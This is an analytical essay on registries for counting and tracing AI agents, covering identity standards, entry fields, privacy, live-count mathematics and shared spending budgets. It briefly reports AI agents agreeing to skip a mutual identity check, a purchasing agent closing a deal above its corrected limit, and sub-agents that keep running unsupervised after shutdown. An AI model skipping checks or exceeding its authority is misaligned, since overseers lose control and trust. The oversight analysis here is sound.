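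Having existing participants vouch for newcomers does not prevent Sybil attacks. If a newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for it, an attacker who controls ten identities can approve any number of new ones. Even an attacker with one weak computer can succeed if the honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of ten and end up with 100 identities. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests, which he considered unrealistic in a large system.

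These conditions are even less realistic for AI agents. An agent waiting for an email needs almost no computing power, so if a puzzle is easy enough for it to solve, a data centre could solve enough of them to pose as a huge number of such agents. Simultaneous testing would require every registered agent in the world to stop work at once to solve a puzzle.

A registry therefore needs an authority that checks something operators can't easily multiply, such as a passport, a company registration or a chip. Drake's design uses chips. Competing registrars can enrol agents, but there is only one index of chips, because with two separate indexes an operator could use the same chip to get an identity from each. The weak point is the registrar, since a dishonest one could invent fingerprints for chips that don't exist. Drake concedes that the index can't detect this or limit the damage.

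Agent registries also differ from Douceur's setting, where two identities for one participant are always a failure, because the 25 instances in the cloud-computing example are supposed to have 25 identifiers and one principal. A registrar can check the principal's passport or company number and group the identifiers by principal, which is enough to enforce a shared spending limit. These checks don't show whether all 25 instances exist. To check that, an outsider would need evidence from the servers they run on.

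### The standards after November 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on agent identity but has not finished a standard for it. Anyone can submit a draft, and Drake's is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed.

The most advanced proposal began as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), including employees of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. It applies OAuth and existing workload standards to agents and defines no new protocol. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the draft, and by September 9 a working-group document had replaced it. Adoption means that the group is developing the text and does not imply approval. According to *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary of the March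 version by the security vendor SecureW2, each agent must have exactly one workload identifier, and static API keys are unsuitable as agent identities. One identifier per agent would be a good basis for counting agents if everyone also agreed on what counts as a single agent.

According to IETF notes from July, the format for workload credentials was in the group's final round of comments, and its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting. The scheme for naming each copy is still an individual proposal, and a later draft has replaced the version in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026). A related IETF draft is closer to what a registry needs, because it would add an agent's model, platform and chain of parents to the information about each copy.

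At the November meeting in San Francisco, the OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session on client identifiers, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). Participants discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying a particular instance of it, which Flanagan says the field has not always kept clear. The meeting did not settle which unit to identify. It also included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do when people delegate tasks to them. The IETF had declined a request for such a session in July, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026).

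Flanagan's main concern is privacy. If an agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruiter, the three services could combine their records and learn that its user has a medical condition and is secretly looking for a job. Giving the agent a different identifier for each service would protect against this, but the services would then report three agents instead of one. A registrar that could link the identifiers would still count the agents correctly, but it would hold the information that Flanagan wants to keep apart.

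## What each entry must record and who may read it

An identifier alone is of little use to a regulator or an investigator, so a registry attaches other facts to it. Each added fact makes the entry more useful to somebody but also reveals more about the person the agent works for. A registry should therefore include a field only if something would go wrong without it.

### A sample entry

The table shows a complete entry for one of the six price collectors in the cloud-computing example, after it has finished its ten minutes of work. The names and numbers are fictional.

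| Field | Sample entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | cq7t-m4xz-82kd | An update to the entry looks like a new agent |
| Model version | Tern 2.1 | A recall can't find the affected agents |
| Deployer | Larkfield AI Ltd | Nobody knows whom to ask to correct the entry or stop the agent |
| Parent instance | hw3n-v9pb-51rs | 25 agents on one job look like 25 unrelated agents |
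| Start time | 4 November 2026, 09:02:11 | Nobody can work out how many agents were running at an earlier moment |
| Last sign of life | 09:12:02 | An agent that has crashed looks like one that is still running |
| End time | 09:12:08 | A finished agent stays in the count until the registry gives up on it |
| Permissions | Read suppliers' price pages; buy price data; start no children | An agent that can only read looks as risky as one that can move money |
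| Spending limit | $5, from the principal's shared allowance of $100 | Each agent could spend the whole $100 |
| Principal | P-40718 (in the registrar's private file: Orrin Foods Ltd) | Nobody can apply the shared allowance, and an investigation may end at the deployer |
| Incident history | 09:10: a supplier reported too many requests | Repeated faults look like isolated ones |
| Activity logs | Larkfield log 88213, kept until 4 May 2027 | Investigators know which agent was involved but not what it did |

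Counting the agents that are currently running requires the fields from the identifier through the end time. Limiting total authority also requires the permissions, the spending limit and some way to tell which agents share a principal. An investigation requires the principal's name, the incident history and the logs.

Several of these fields are harder to fill in than they look. A conversation that a user resumes after a month keeps its identifier, so its entry needs a list of start and end times instead of one pair. The registry can record an agent's last sign of life only if the agent's host sends a short message at regular intervals. How long to wait before dropping a silent entry is a separate decision, but it requires a record of when the last message came.

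Each entry should record the model version, not just a link to a system card. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the original card. Entries that relied on the card would have grouped together agents running different versions. When an agent moves to another model, the entry should also keep the old version and its dates, because a recall may need to cover work the agent did before the move.

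The registry needs the parent field to show which agents have lost their supervisor, although the total would be correct without it. Reid and colleagues describe what happens when someone shuts down an agent and the sub-agents it started keep running, unseen and unsupervised. They recommend that a shutdown pass down the chain automatically, and that every agent have a maximum lifespan in case the shutdown doesn't reach it. A registry with parent links and end times could list every running agent whose parent has stopped. Some of those agents would be finishing legitimate work, but deployers would know which ones to check.

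### Limits, principals and logs

An agent's permissions are easy to record for one system but hard to assess together across several. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), which proposes a governance scheme for the accounts and credentials that software uses, calls for companies to monitor each agent's combined privileges across all their systems. Permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer files in one system and send email from another can leak the files.

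Recording a spending limit doesn't enforce it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000. Several days into a negotiation, the person responsible corrects the limit to $10,000, the intended figure. The agent had checked its authority only once, at the start, and closes a deal above the new limit. Even if a registry had shown the corrected limit, the purchase would still have gone ahead. Whoever processes the payment has to check the limit at that moment, and for a shared allowance they also need to know how much the principal's other agents have already spent.

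To apply a shared allowance, a payment service only needs the principal field to contain a reference, such as P-40718, that shows whether two agents have the same principal. An investigator needs the name behind the reference. Estonia's scheme also depends on a link between a code and a person. The reference matters because one person can have many agents. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If those were all the principals, they had an average of about 88 agents each.

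A single principal field isn't always enough. Reid and colleagues note that several principals may share the account an agent uses, or that one agent may serve several people with no record of whom it is serving at a given time. For an office assistant that takes requests from 30 employees, the registry entry can name the employer, but a log needs to name the principal for each task.

Incident reports can concern one instance, one user or a whole system. A price-collecting agent that runs for ten minutes will rarely have an incident history, so the records of other agents on the same system are a better guide to its behaviour. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with an incident database for each system, and adding one for each instance if agents start to run for longer. The registry must also accept reports about agents that have stopped, because a supplier may not notice the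 damage an agent caused until the next day.

The deployer should keep the logs, and the registry entry should point to them. Reid and colleagues want the logs to cover each agent's actions, its messages to other agents, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context, so a registry that stored them for every agent would hold a vast collection of private conversations. A pointer is enough, provided that every line of the log includes the identifier, as Kurtz and Krawiecka require. Otherwise an investigator may find the right log but be unable to tell which of a thousand copies of the agent took which action. Even complete logs may not show who was at fault, since harm can come from many actions that were each reasonable.

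### What the proposals would record

Four proposals describe at least part of an entry. They are designed for tracing agents or controlling what agents can do, and the records they describe are incomplete for counting agents.

| Proposal | What it would record | What a live count would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Identifier, system card, the system's past incidents, and the IDs of ancestor and descendant instances | Last sign of life and end time; the start time is optional |
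| Kurtz and Krawiecka | Identifier, model version, owner, business purpose, creation date, access rights, connected systems and date of next review | Last sign of life |
| Reid and colleagues | An identifier for each instance, a named owner, and logs of the whole chain of actions | Last sign of life, recorded outside the logs |
| Blycha and colleagues | In public, the agent's registration and changes in its legal status; in private, its permissions, contracts and significant acts | Whether the agent is running |

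None of these lists includes the time an agent was last known to be running. The review date in Kurtz and Krawiecka comes closest, because an owner who has to confirm each entry from time to time will notice some agents that have stopped. That could work for an agent that handles a company's invoices all year, but the price collector will have finished long before anyone reviews its entry.

Blycha and colleagues keep a "live legal status" for each agent on a private system separate from the public registry. This status covers only the agent's authority to act. An agent can keep that authority for months while its software is switched off, so a count of valid registrations would include every agent that is allowed to run, including those that are switched off.

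Their design is much stronger on permissions. Each agent has a machine-readable mandate, and the system checks the agent's actions against it before they take effect. A sub-agent gets its own entry under its parent's, with authority no wider than the parent's. Blycha and colleagues also summarise a proposal by Avishka Wickramaratna in which each agent's "permission envelope" would set its spending limits, the assets it may hold, whether it may borrow or delegate, and when its authority expires. These are nearly all the fields that a limit on total authority would need.

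For company agents, it would be useful to add business purpose, which appears in Kurtz and Krawiecka, to the sample entry. If an agent registered to collect prices starts sending emails, something has probably gone wrong. A registry should leave out a personal agent's purpose (for example, "find a divorce lawyer") because it may be the most private fact in the entry.

### Following scam calls to their source

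Chan and colleagues imagine a case of phone fraud that illustrates what parent links add. An agent's sub-agents make the fraudulent calls, possibly through several deployers. The telephone company receives each sub-agent's ID and stores it with the record of the call. When victims complain, the company alerts the police. The police go to the sub-agents' deployers, with a warrant if they need the logs, and follow the parent links back to the original agent and its user.

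Without those links, the trail could stop at the sub-agents, because the "user" in a sub-agent's record is another piece of software, perhaps running at a different company. Once the police have found the original agent, they can also use its list of descendants to find the other callers, including any that no victim has reported, and each deployer can shut down the ones it runs. A regulator would also learn that 50 callers belong to one fraud, which calls for a different response from 50 separate frauds.

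The user can break the links by pasting the agent's script and list of phone numbers into 50 new chats by hand. The deployer would see somebody opening new chats, so none of the 50 entries would have a parent. Comparing the text of the chats would be invasive and might still fail, since fraudsters can reword a script.

This trick hinders the investigation more than it affects the count, since there are still 50 entries for 50 instances. The police can trace any one caller to the account that opened it, but they can no longer go directly from that caller to the rest. They can still regroup the callers if every chat belongs to one account or if the registrar has checked who the principal is. If the user has spread the chats across accounts with false details, the police may never connect the callers. A spending limit on the principal still holds if the principal's identity is genuine.

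A user could avoid IDs by running agents at home or choosing a deployer that doesn't issue them. Chan and colleagues suggest that a telephone company could refuse to connect agents without IDs in response. That would make the registry more complete and harder to avoid.

### Tracking, surveillance and exclusion

Websites use cookies, small files stored in a browser, to recognise returning visitors. Chan and colleagues warn that services could use agent IDs in the same way, even if an ID contains nothing about the user. People can delete their cookies, but an identifier that follows a personal agent for years, through every session and change of model, would be much harder to get rid of. The rules that make a count accurate, such as keeping the same identifier when a user reopens a session, also make tracking easier.

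Agents reveal more about their users than browsers do. A browsing history might show that somebody looked at several airlines, but Flanagan points out that an agent's instructions can also reveal why the person is travelling and how much they are willing to pay. Whoever can recognise the agent can try to influence it. Chan and colleagues expect advertisers to try to get agents to buy or recommend their products, and political groups to try to use agents to sway users' votes.

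Someone has to keep the records linking identifiers to people, and a government can demand them. Chan and colleagues worry about governments forcing deployers to reveal the users of particular systems. A registry would make this easier, because a government could make one demand instead of hundreds. For example, it could collect the IDs of agents that had visited an opposition newspaper's website and ask the registrar who was behind them. A thief could also steal the records in a single break-in. Removing names offers limited protection, since start times and incident reports may be enough to identify someone.

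The entry is also likely to grow. If a fact about users turns out to correlate with fraud, services will want it in the entry and may then rank people by it. Chan and colleagues compare this to automated filters for abusive language, which can be biased against African American English. A person could lose access to a bank because they resemble people who commit fraud, and might never learn why.

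People whose agents have no ID could be even worse off. If agents with IDs prefer to deal with each other, Chan and colleagues think the rest could be at a severe disadvantage, and users might have no real choice but to accept the loss of privacy. People who run their own agents, sometimes for privacy, would need an easy way to get an ID or would have to move to a company's service. Flanagan mentions that some people rely on agents because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. If a site turns their agent away, they may not be able to use the site at all.

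All this also makes the count less accurate. People who fear the registry will run unregistered agents, which lowers its coverage, or borrow someone else's ID, which puts the wrong principal in the entry.

### What each protection costs

The most promising reply is selective disclosure, showing each reader only the fields they need. The registry that Blycha and colleagues describe has a "name-blind" public part. Anyone can look up an agent and see that it is registered, that an identified person or company answers for it, and that nobody has revoked its authority, but the public record has no names, contract terms or prices, and nobody can search it by a person's name. The registrar keeps the names, discloses them as the law provides, and uses them to stop people whose agents have lost their authority from registering again. The agents' permissions also stay private, whereas Arbel and colleagues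 would publish the permissions of their algorithmic corporations.

Selective disclosure can also mean answering a question about a fact without revealing the fact. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that proves it has enough money without revealing the account balance. Flanagan makes the more general point that a service can verify that an agent is authorized to do something without knowing who authorized it. Proving that a model's training data came from a permitted country without disclosing the data is much further off. Kurtz and Krawiecka conclude that no current large-scale training process produces the evidence this would require.

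Ordinary software outside the model should control access to the fields, rather than the agent itself, because an agent may not follow its instructions. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an experiment in which two agents were told to verify each other's identity but, in one run, agreed to skip the check in one direction. Access control does not stop a service that legitimately learns a name from passing it on. Hiding the other fields also does nothing to limit tracking unless the agent has a different identifier for each service.

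The registry could leave out names altogether if a deployer or an identity company checked each principal and gave the registry a reference number. Payment cards work in a similar way. A shop needs a card number and the bank's approval, but only the bank that issued the card needs to know who holds it. Card companies have begun to accommodate agents too. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. With it, the shop, its bank and the card issuer can all tell when an agent made the purchase instead of the cardholder.

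This arrangement works well for counting, since the total doesn't depend on names. It also works for investigations if the issuer keeps its records and a court can order it to hand them over. A government would have to approach the right issuer for each name, which is slower than searching one database, though a determined government could demand every issuer's files. The arrangement works least well for limiting total authority, because a principal with three issuers would have three allowances, just as someone with three credit cards has three credit limits. Combining the allowances would require matching people across issuers, which would recreate the central list.

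Deleting old entries protects people against thieves and future governments. To count running agents, the registry could delete each entry soon after its agent stops and keep the total, but it could not check that total later. To enforce a spending limit, the registry must keep entries for the whole spending period, because a daily limit doesn't work if the morning's spending is deleted at noon. Investigations require keeping entries for longer. In the story about the home router, the FBI arrived three months after the event, so a registry that deleted everything after 30 days would have had no record of it.

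Kurtz and Krawiecka note that requirements to keep logs may conflict with the European Union's data protection rules, under which organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. The public registry that Blycha and colleagues describe also presents a technical obstacle to deleting personal data, because it is designed so that nobody can delete an entry without detection. The registrar could still delete the name behind an old entry and leave the rest in place, but it could then no longer recognise a banned principal who came back. It would therefore probably have to keep names attached to revoked agents longer than others.

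The most private option is to publish only totals and let nobody outside the deployers see the entries. Each deployer would report, for example, that it was running 12,000 agents on a given model. Totals would be nearly as useful as a full registry for judging how large a shared fault could be, but they wouldn't help find a scammer or apply one allowance to agents at several companies. Outsiders can't check a total by itself, so regulators would have to trust the deployers or audit a sample of their records. Very small totals should stay secret, since "one agent at this clinic" may identify a patient.

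| Protection | Live count | Limit on total authority | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Works | Works if payment services can get a yes or no before each payment | Works with legal access to the hidden fields |
| Names held only by issuers | Works | Works within one issuer | Works if the issuer has kept its records |
| Early deletion | Works, but nobody can recheck old totals | Works if entries outlast the spending period | Fails after deletion |
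| Totals only | Works if regulators can trust or audit deployers | Fails across deployers | Fails |

None of these measures helps a person who has no ID. Services could keep admitting unregistered agents, as Chan and colleagues recommend, and require IDs only for large payments. Lawmakers could also exempt personal agents and register only those that act for companies and public bodies. A limit on large payments would still work under the first approach, because unregistered agents couldn't make them. Under either approach, a count of agents would have to include an estimate of the unregistered ones, which might well be the majority if personal agents were exempt.

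## Turning registry entries into a count

Even if every agent were in the registry, someone would still have to turn the start and end times into a count, and the same entries can give several different counts. Suppose two companies each start 24 agents a day, and each agent runs for an hour. The first company starts one every hour, and the second starts all 24 at noon. Both average one running agent over the day, but the first never has more than one at a time, while the second has 24 from noon until one o'clock.

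A limit should apply to the live count, which the registry should check whenever someone asks to start another instance. A limit of ten would not affect the hourly company but would force the noon company to spread out its work. A limit on the daily average would not stop 24 agents from running at noon. A limit on starts would treat the two companies alike and discourage harmless practices. For example, *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a system in which a long-running agent can retire by passing on what it knows to a fresh agent. Each handover adds a start, but apart from a short overlap, the number of agents at work stays the same.

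The peak is worth publishing too, because it shows how close a deployer came to its limit. But a regulator can't add deployers' peaks together to get a total, because they may occur at different times. If one company peaks at 200,000 agents during the European morning and another at 200,000 during the Californian evening, the two may never have had 400,000 running at the same time. For a total, the regulator needs live counts taken at the same moment.

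### Little's law

A result from the mathematics of queues, called Little's law, gives the average live count without anyone having to watch the registry continuously:

live count = start rate × average running time

If deployers start two million instances an hour and each runs for six minutes, an average of 200,000 are running at any time. The instances running at noon are those that started after 11:54, and about 200,000 start in those six minutes. This relationship, known as Little's law, also holds when running times vary and starts come in bursts, provided the averages cover a long period and the number of running instances isn't steadily growing or shrinking.

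The running time in the formula has to be the mean, which can be far from typical. Suppose 99% of instances run for one minute and 1% run for 501 minutes. The mean is still six minutes, so there are 200,000 live instances, but the long-running 1% account for about 167,000 of them. Using the median of one minute would give a count of about 33,000.

Real running times are similarly uneven. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its programming agent, lasts about 45 seconds. By early January, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A turn ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so one session can contain many turns. Neither figure can go into the formula, which needs the mean running time of a whole instance.

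### What developers and researchers have published

Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* measured how many sessions each user had active at once over 30 days of Claude Code data. At their peak, 84% of users had one or two, and 4.7% had four or more. Users had several sessions active for 6.1% of their total active time, so adding up everyone's peaks would greatly exaggerate the live count.

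The data did not show sub-agents within a session, so an agent with 17 copies would appear as one. This gap is serious because coding agents now widely support sub-agents, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March. The makers of Kimi K2.5 give a maximum of 100 sub-agents, but converting sessions into instances requires an average. If a typical session had two sub-agents running throughout, the live count would be three times the number of sessions.

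A later Anthropic analysis puts the average Claude Code user at 20 hours a week. If a million such users each had one session running during those hours, an average of about 119,000 sessions would be live at any moment. If all those hours fell within the same 40-hour working week, the average during working hours would be 500,000.

Even the company serving a model may be unable to count instances of agents that customers build themselves. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably tell which requests to its public API belong to the same agent session. An instance identifier in each request would solve this if customers assigned the identifiers correctly.

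Like Epoch AI's estimate of digital workers, the largest published number measures agents' work rather than the number of agents. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests (proposed changes) on public GitHub to coding agents, 83% of them to Claude Code. This total also mixes units, because it counts pull requests for OpenAI's Codex but automatic saves after each prompt for Replit's agent.

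### Entries that outlive their agents

A registry adds one to its count when an instance starts and subtracts one when it ends. If an agent crashes before reporting its end, its entry stays in the count. Suppose this happens to 1% of the two million instances that start each hour. The registry then gains 20,000 dead entries an hour. After ten hours it has 200,000 dead entries alongside 200,000 live instances, so its count is double the number of live instances, and after a day it is 3.4 times that number.

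The usual remedy is to let an entry lapse unless the instance or its host regularly renews it. If entries lapse after 15 minutes, each dead one stays for about a quarter of an hour. Little's law applies to dead entries as well: 20,000 an hour times a quarter of an hour is 5,000, an excess of 2.5%. In general:

excess = share of ends not reported × time before lapse ÷ average running time

The start rate cancels out, so the percentage error is no larger for a bigger registry, but it is larger when agents are short-lived. If the average instance ran for one minute instead of six, the same 15-minute rule would give an excess of 15%.

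The registrar can also use Little's law to detect dead entries. It multiplies the start rate by the average running time of instances that reported their end, then compares the result with the recorded count. In the ten-hour example, the calculation gives 200,000 and the registry shows 400,000. The registrar should use several days of data, because over a short period the longest-running agents won't have finished and the average will be too low.

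### The cost of frequent renewal

Two recent designs allow renewals much more often than every few minutes. In *Co-TAP* (2025), a set of protocols for communication between agents, temporary services are supposed to renew every 15 seconds, and the registry deletes them after 60 seconds without a renewal. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, lets each agent choose a reporting interval between one second and five minutes. The server marks an agent "unreachable" after two and a half intervals without a report.

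The table applies these rules to a registry with 200,000 live instances, of which 1% never report their end.

| Rule | Renewals per second | Dead entries in the count | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew every 5 minutes, lapse after 15 | 667 | 5,000 | 2.5% |
| ASP at its slowest: renew every 5 minutes, unreachable after 12.5 | 667 | 4,167 | 2.1% |
| Co-TAP: renew every 15 seconds, lapse after 60 | 13,333 | 333 | 0.17% |
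| ASP with a 10-second interval | 20,000 | 139 | 0.07% |

Switching from the 15-minute rule to Co-TAP's removes an error of about 2% but takes 20 times as many messages. Few uses of a live count need that precision. If quick detection matters for other reasons, a host can send one message covering all its instances, so the number of messages depends on the number of hosts.

A renewal shows only that something has reported recently, according to *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes software for supervising agents. Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending renewals from the agent's main loop, because a separate background process could keep reporting after the agent had frozen. Agents can also include a counter that rises with each step of work, and the server marks an agent "stalled" if the counter stops during a task. A stalled agent should stay in the live count, since it still has its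 permissions and may resume.

Short deadlines also make the registry more sensitive to lost connections. Suppose a data centre with 30,000 running agents loses contact with the registry for 20 minutes. Under the 15-minute rule, the count drops by 30,000, although the agents may still be working, and rises again when contact resumes. Unless the agents reconnect under their old identifiers, the registry will record 30,000 new starts.

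A registry would do better to treat a silent agent differently from a silent host. If a host is in contact but no longer lists one of its agents, that agent has probably stopped and its entry can lapse. If a host with 30,000 of 200,000 registered agents goes silent, the registry could report 170,000 agents as confirmed and 30,000 as out of contact, but it should count all 200,000 towards any limit. Otherwise a deployer could disconnect a data centre, wait 15 minutes and start another 30,000 agents elsewhere.

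### Speed, idle time and permissions

An accurate live count can still be a poor measure of what the agents can do. Anthropic offers a fast mode for its Opus 4.6 model that produces output 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version. If that cut the average running time from 6 minutes to 2.4, two million starts an hour would leave 80,000 instances live instead of 200,000. The live count would fall by 60%, but the agents would do the same amount of work. A fixed limit on the live count therefore allows more work as models get faster.

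The differences in speed could become much larger. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicts that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed. Counting each copy as one human-speed thinker would understate the amount of thinking by a factor of 50. Total output per second is a better measure for comparing capacity than the number of instances.

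Idle agents distort the count in the other direction, because they add to the total while doing nothing. A registry could list them separately, as Gosmar and colleagues do, but it shouldn't ignore them, because a thousand idle agents with access to bank accounts could all start making payments within seconds.

Permissions probably matter most for safety. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million agent actions and estimated that 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Neither percentage can be worked out from the number of agents alone.

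### Weighting the count by authority

Suppose an agent with a $50 spending limit starts 17 copies of itself. The headcount is 18 whether or not the copies share the parent's limit. A count weighted by authority adds up what the live agents may spend, including each shared limit only once. It gives $900 if each copy gets its own $50 limit and $50 if all 18 agents share the parent's.

Weighting agents by how much they can spend misses other forms of authority. An agent that can delete a hospital's records but can't buy anything would have a weight of zero. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits on six quantities, including irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data and the total damage an agent could do. There is no obvious way to convert one of these into another, so a registry should publish separate totals for dollars and irreversible actions instead of combining them into one score.

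In that design, a child's ceiling cannot exceed its parent's. This rule alone would not prevent the $900 outcome, because a child with $50 has no more than its parent had. Separate tokens have the same weakness. Arbel and colleagues describe an agent that gives each of its copies a token with specific permissions, including purchases of up to $100. They point out that a seller can check a token without knowing how many copies exist. The check is enough to approve a single purchase, but it does not limit what the copies spend together.

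To keep the group within $50, the registry has to act before each copy starts:

1. The parent requests a child and states how much of its allowance the child needs.
2. The registry checks that the parent is live and has that much left.
3. The registry subtracts the amount from the parent's balance and creates the child's entry, in a single operation that either succeeds completely or changes nothing.
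4. The child receives its credential only once the entry exists.

Without the single operation, two simultaneous $30 requests could both pass the check against the same $50. The parent's $50 should come out of the principal's allowance in the same way.

Several agent frameworks already divide budgets like this. *L3M* (2026) treats a child's budget as a loan, refuses any loan larger than the parent's balance, and returns the loan when the child retires. A small error can defeat the scheme. An earlier version of *Concordat* (2026) accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $50 could have "given" a child −$50 and ended up with $100.

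The calculation also has to include the parent's own spending. If a parent handed out its whole $50 and could still spend $50 itself, the group could spend $100. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a family of agents of any size stays within the original budget if every parent's own costs plus its children's budgets fit within its budget. An agent without children can't exceed its own budget. Its parent's costs plus all the children's budgets fit within the parent's budget, so the parent and its children together stay within that budget too. The same argument applies at each level up to the original agent.

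If $50 is split equally among 18 agents, each gets $2.78, so none can make a $10 purchase even if the others need nothing. The alternative is one balance for the whole family. *FactGate* (2026) does this for access to data. All descendants draw on the original task's ledger, so starting more of them creates no new allowance. But agents have to contact the ledger every time they use a shared balance. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that when a broken connection separates two groups of agents, unallocated shared money can't remain available to both without a risk of overspending, because neither group can tell whether the other has already spent it.

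They also show why a registry shouldn't release an agent's allowance just because the agent has stopped responding. Suppose two agents may each make one payment. Agent B makes its payment, and agent A sends its own, but A's confirmation gets lost. The software assumes A has stopped running and makes its allowance available again. B spends that too, and then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments when they had permission for two. The registry can therefore drop an entry from the live count after 15 minutes, but it must keep the agent's allowance reserved until the payment service confirms whether the payment went through.

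Human approval would be a further safeguard. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, requires a person to sign for every new sub-agent and takes the sub-agent's limits out of the parent's remaining budget. This is practical for a company with a few purchasing agents, but not for a system with two million starts an hour.

### Overlapping registries and late reports

Adding up the totals of several registries will count some agents more than once. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a system that deliberately sends updates about the same agents to two registries, one for operations and one for analysis. Under Gosmar and colleagues' draft, an agent that reports to several servers registers with each, and the draft does not cover combining the servers' totals.

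If two registries list 120,000 and 100,000 live instances and 20,000 appear in both, the correct total is 200,000. Finding the overlap is easy if each instance has the same identifier everywhere. If an instance uses different identifiers to protect its user's privacy, the registrars need some way to link them. A simpler rule would make one registry responsible for counting each instance and require any other entry to be marked as a copy. Registries also need a rule about who registers an agent, because otherwise the company running it and the company serving its model might both do so.

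Late reports distort the count when start and end reports have different delays. If all reports are three minutes late, the registry has an accurate count from three minutes ago. If only the start reports are late, it misses every instance that started in the last three minutes, which could be up to 100,000 of the 200,000. Each report should include the time of the event so the registrar can correct earlier totals. Gosmar and colleagues let agents store reports during a short outage and send them together later. Each report has a sequence number, so an old one goes into the history without overwriting the agent's current state.

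Copies of the registry add further delay. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) propose in *AgentHub*, a design for a registry of published agents, that such copies pass on changes within a fixed time. A statistician can wait for corrections, but a limit on the number of instances has to be applied using the entries the registry holds when someone asks to start another.

### Registering in blocks

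If individual entries are too expensive, a deployer could register agents in blocks. At a tenth of a cent per entry, individually registering two million new instances an hour would cost $48,000 a day. A block might cover up to 10,000 simultaneous instances with the same model version, principal and permissions. Because the block sizes would add up only to a maximum, the deployer would report every minute how many instances were live in each block, and the registry would add up those numbers. With 20 full blocks, the registry would receive 20 messages a minute for 200,000 live instances.

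The deployer would still have to give each instance an identifier and keep a list of start and end times for auditors. As when deployers publish only totals, no one could trace a particular instance through the registry itself. The registry also wouldn't show if an instance appeared elsewhere. Any dead entries would be in the deployer's records, where outsiders would be less likely to spot them.

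Gosmar and colleagues similarly recommend that the platform report under one lasting identifier for all agents that exist only for a single request. But without a count of how many are running, a thousand instances would look like one.

Each block should have a shared allowance, just as a parent and its copies should. Agents that can move large sums should have individual entries, since there are likely to be fewer of them and a mistake about one would cost more.

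## Who could keep the registry

The count of agents depends on reports from somebody who can see them start and stop, whether they have individual entries or share a block. Suppose a travel company runs 1,000 booking agents, each made up of three instances: one plans the trip, one searches for flights and one checks the result. The agents' software runs on 40 servers rented from a cloud company and sends requests to a model that its developer runs elsewhere. In one hour, 300 of the agents buy a ticket.

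The travel company can count 1,000 agents and 3,000 instances. The developer can count at most 3,000 conversations and may not know that they belong in groups of three. The cloud company can count 40 servers. The bank can count 300 buyers if the agents identify themselves, or one customer if they all pay from the travel company's account. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation behind a worldwide system of company identifiers, describes a similar division. It lists five parties to a typical agent payment (the consumer, the AI provider, the cloud provider, a payment startup and the bank), each with duties that are unclear by default.

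| Possible registrar | What it sees | What it misses | Reason to misreport | Whether a law can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer serving its own model | Requests, their text and the paying account | Which conversations form one agent; agents on other models | To stay under a limit or impress investors | Yes, where it does business |
| Cloud company | The customer, the hardware and the hours rented | Usually, the software inside | To keep a large customer | Yes, where it does business |
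| Firm deploying agents | Its agents' tasks, permissions and instances | Agents its staff run without telling it; other firms' agents | To avoid limits, fees and blame | Yes, but there are a great many firms |
| Bank, payment network or website | Agents that come to it | Agents that go elsewhere or log in as their user | To avoid blame for fraud, or to pass agents off as human visitors | Banks easily, websites less so |
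| State registrar | Whatever others report | Whatever they don't report | To hide the government's own agents | Only if courts can overrule it |
| Federation of registrars | Agents that any member enrols | Agents that no member enrols | Members gain customers by being lenient | Each member separately |

### Developers and deployers

A model host is a company that runs a model and answers requests to it. Developers host their own models, and other companies host models with downloadable weights. Each request usually contains the whole conversation so far, so each new request from an instance repeats the earlier text and adds to it. A host could use this pattern to group requests by instance, but the method fails when an agent replaces its history with a summary to save space. The host also couldn't tell from this pattern whether three conversations belong to three agents or to one.

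A host sees more if it also runs the loop of planning, acting and observing. According to GLEIF, Anthropic announced an option for its Claude Managed Agents service in May 2026 that runs the loop on Anthropic's systems and the agent's tools on computers the customer controls. Anthropic could count those loops directly, but not the ones that customers run themselves.

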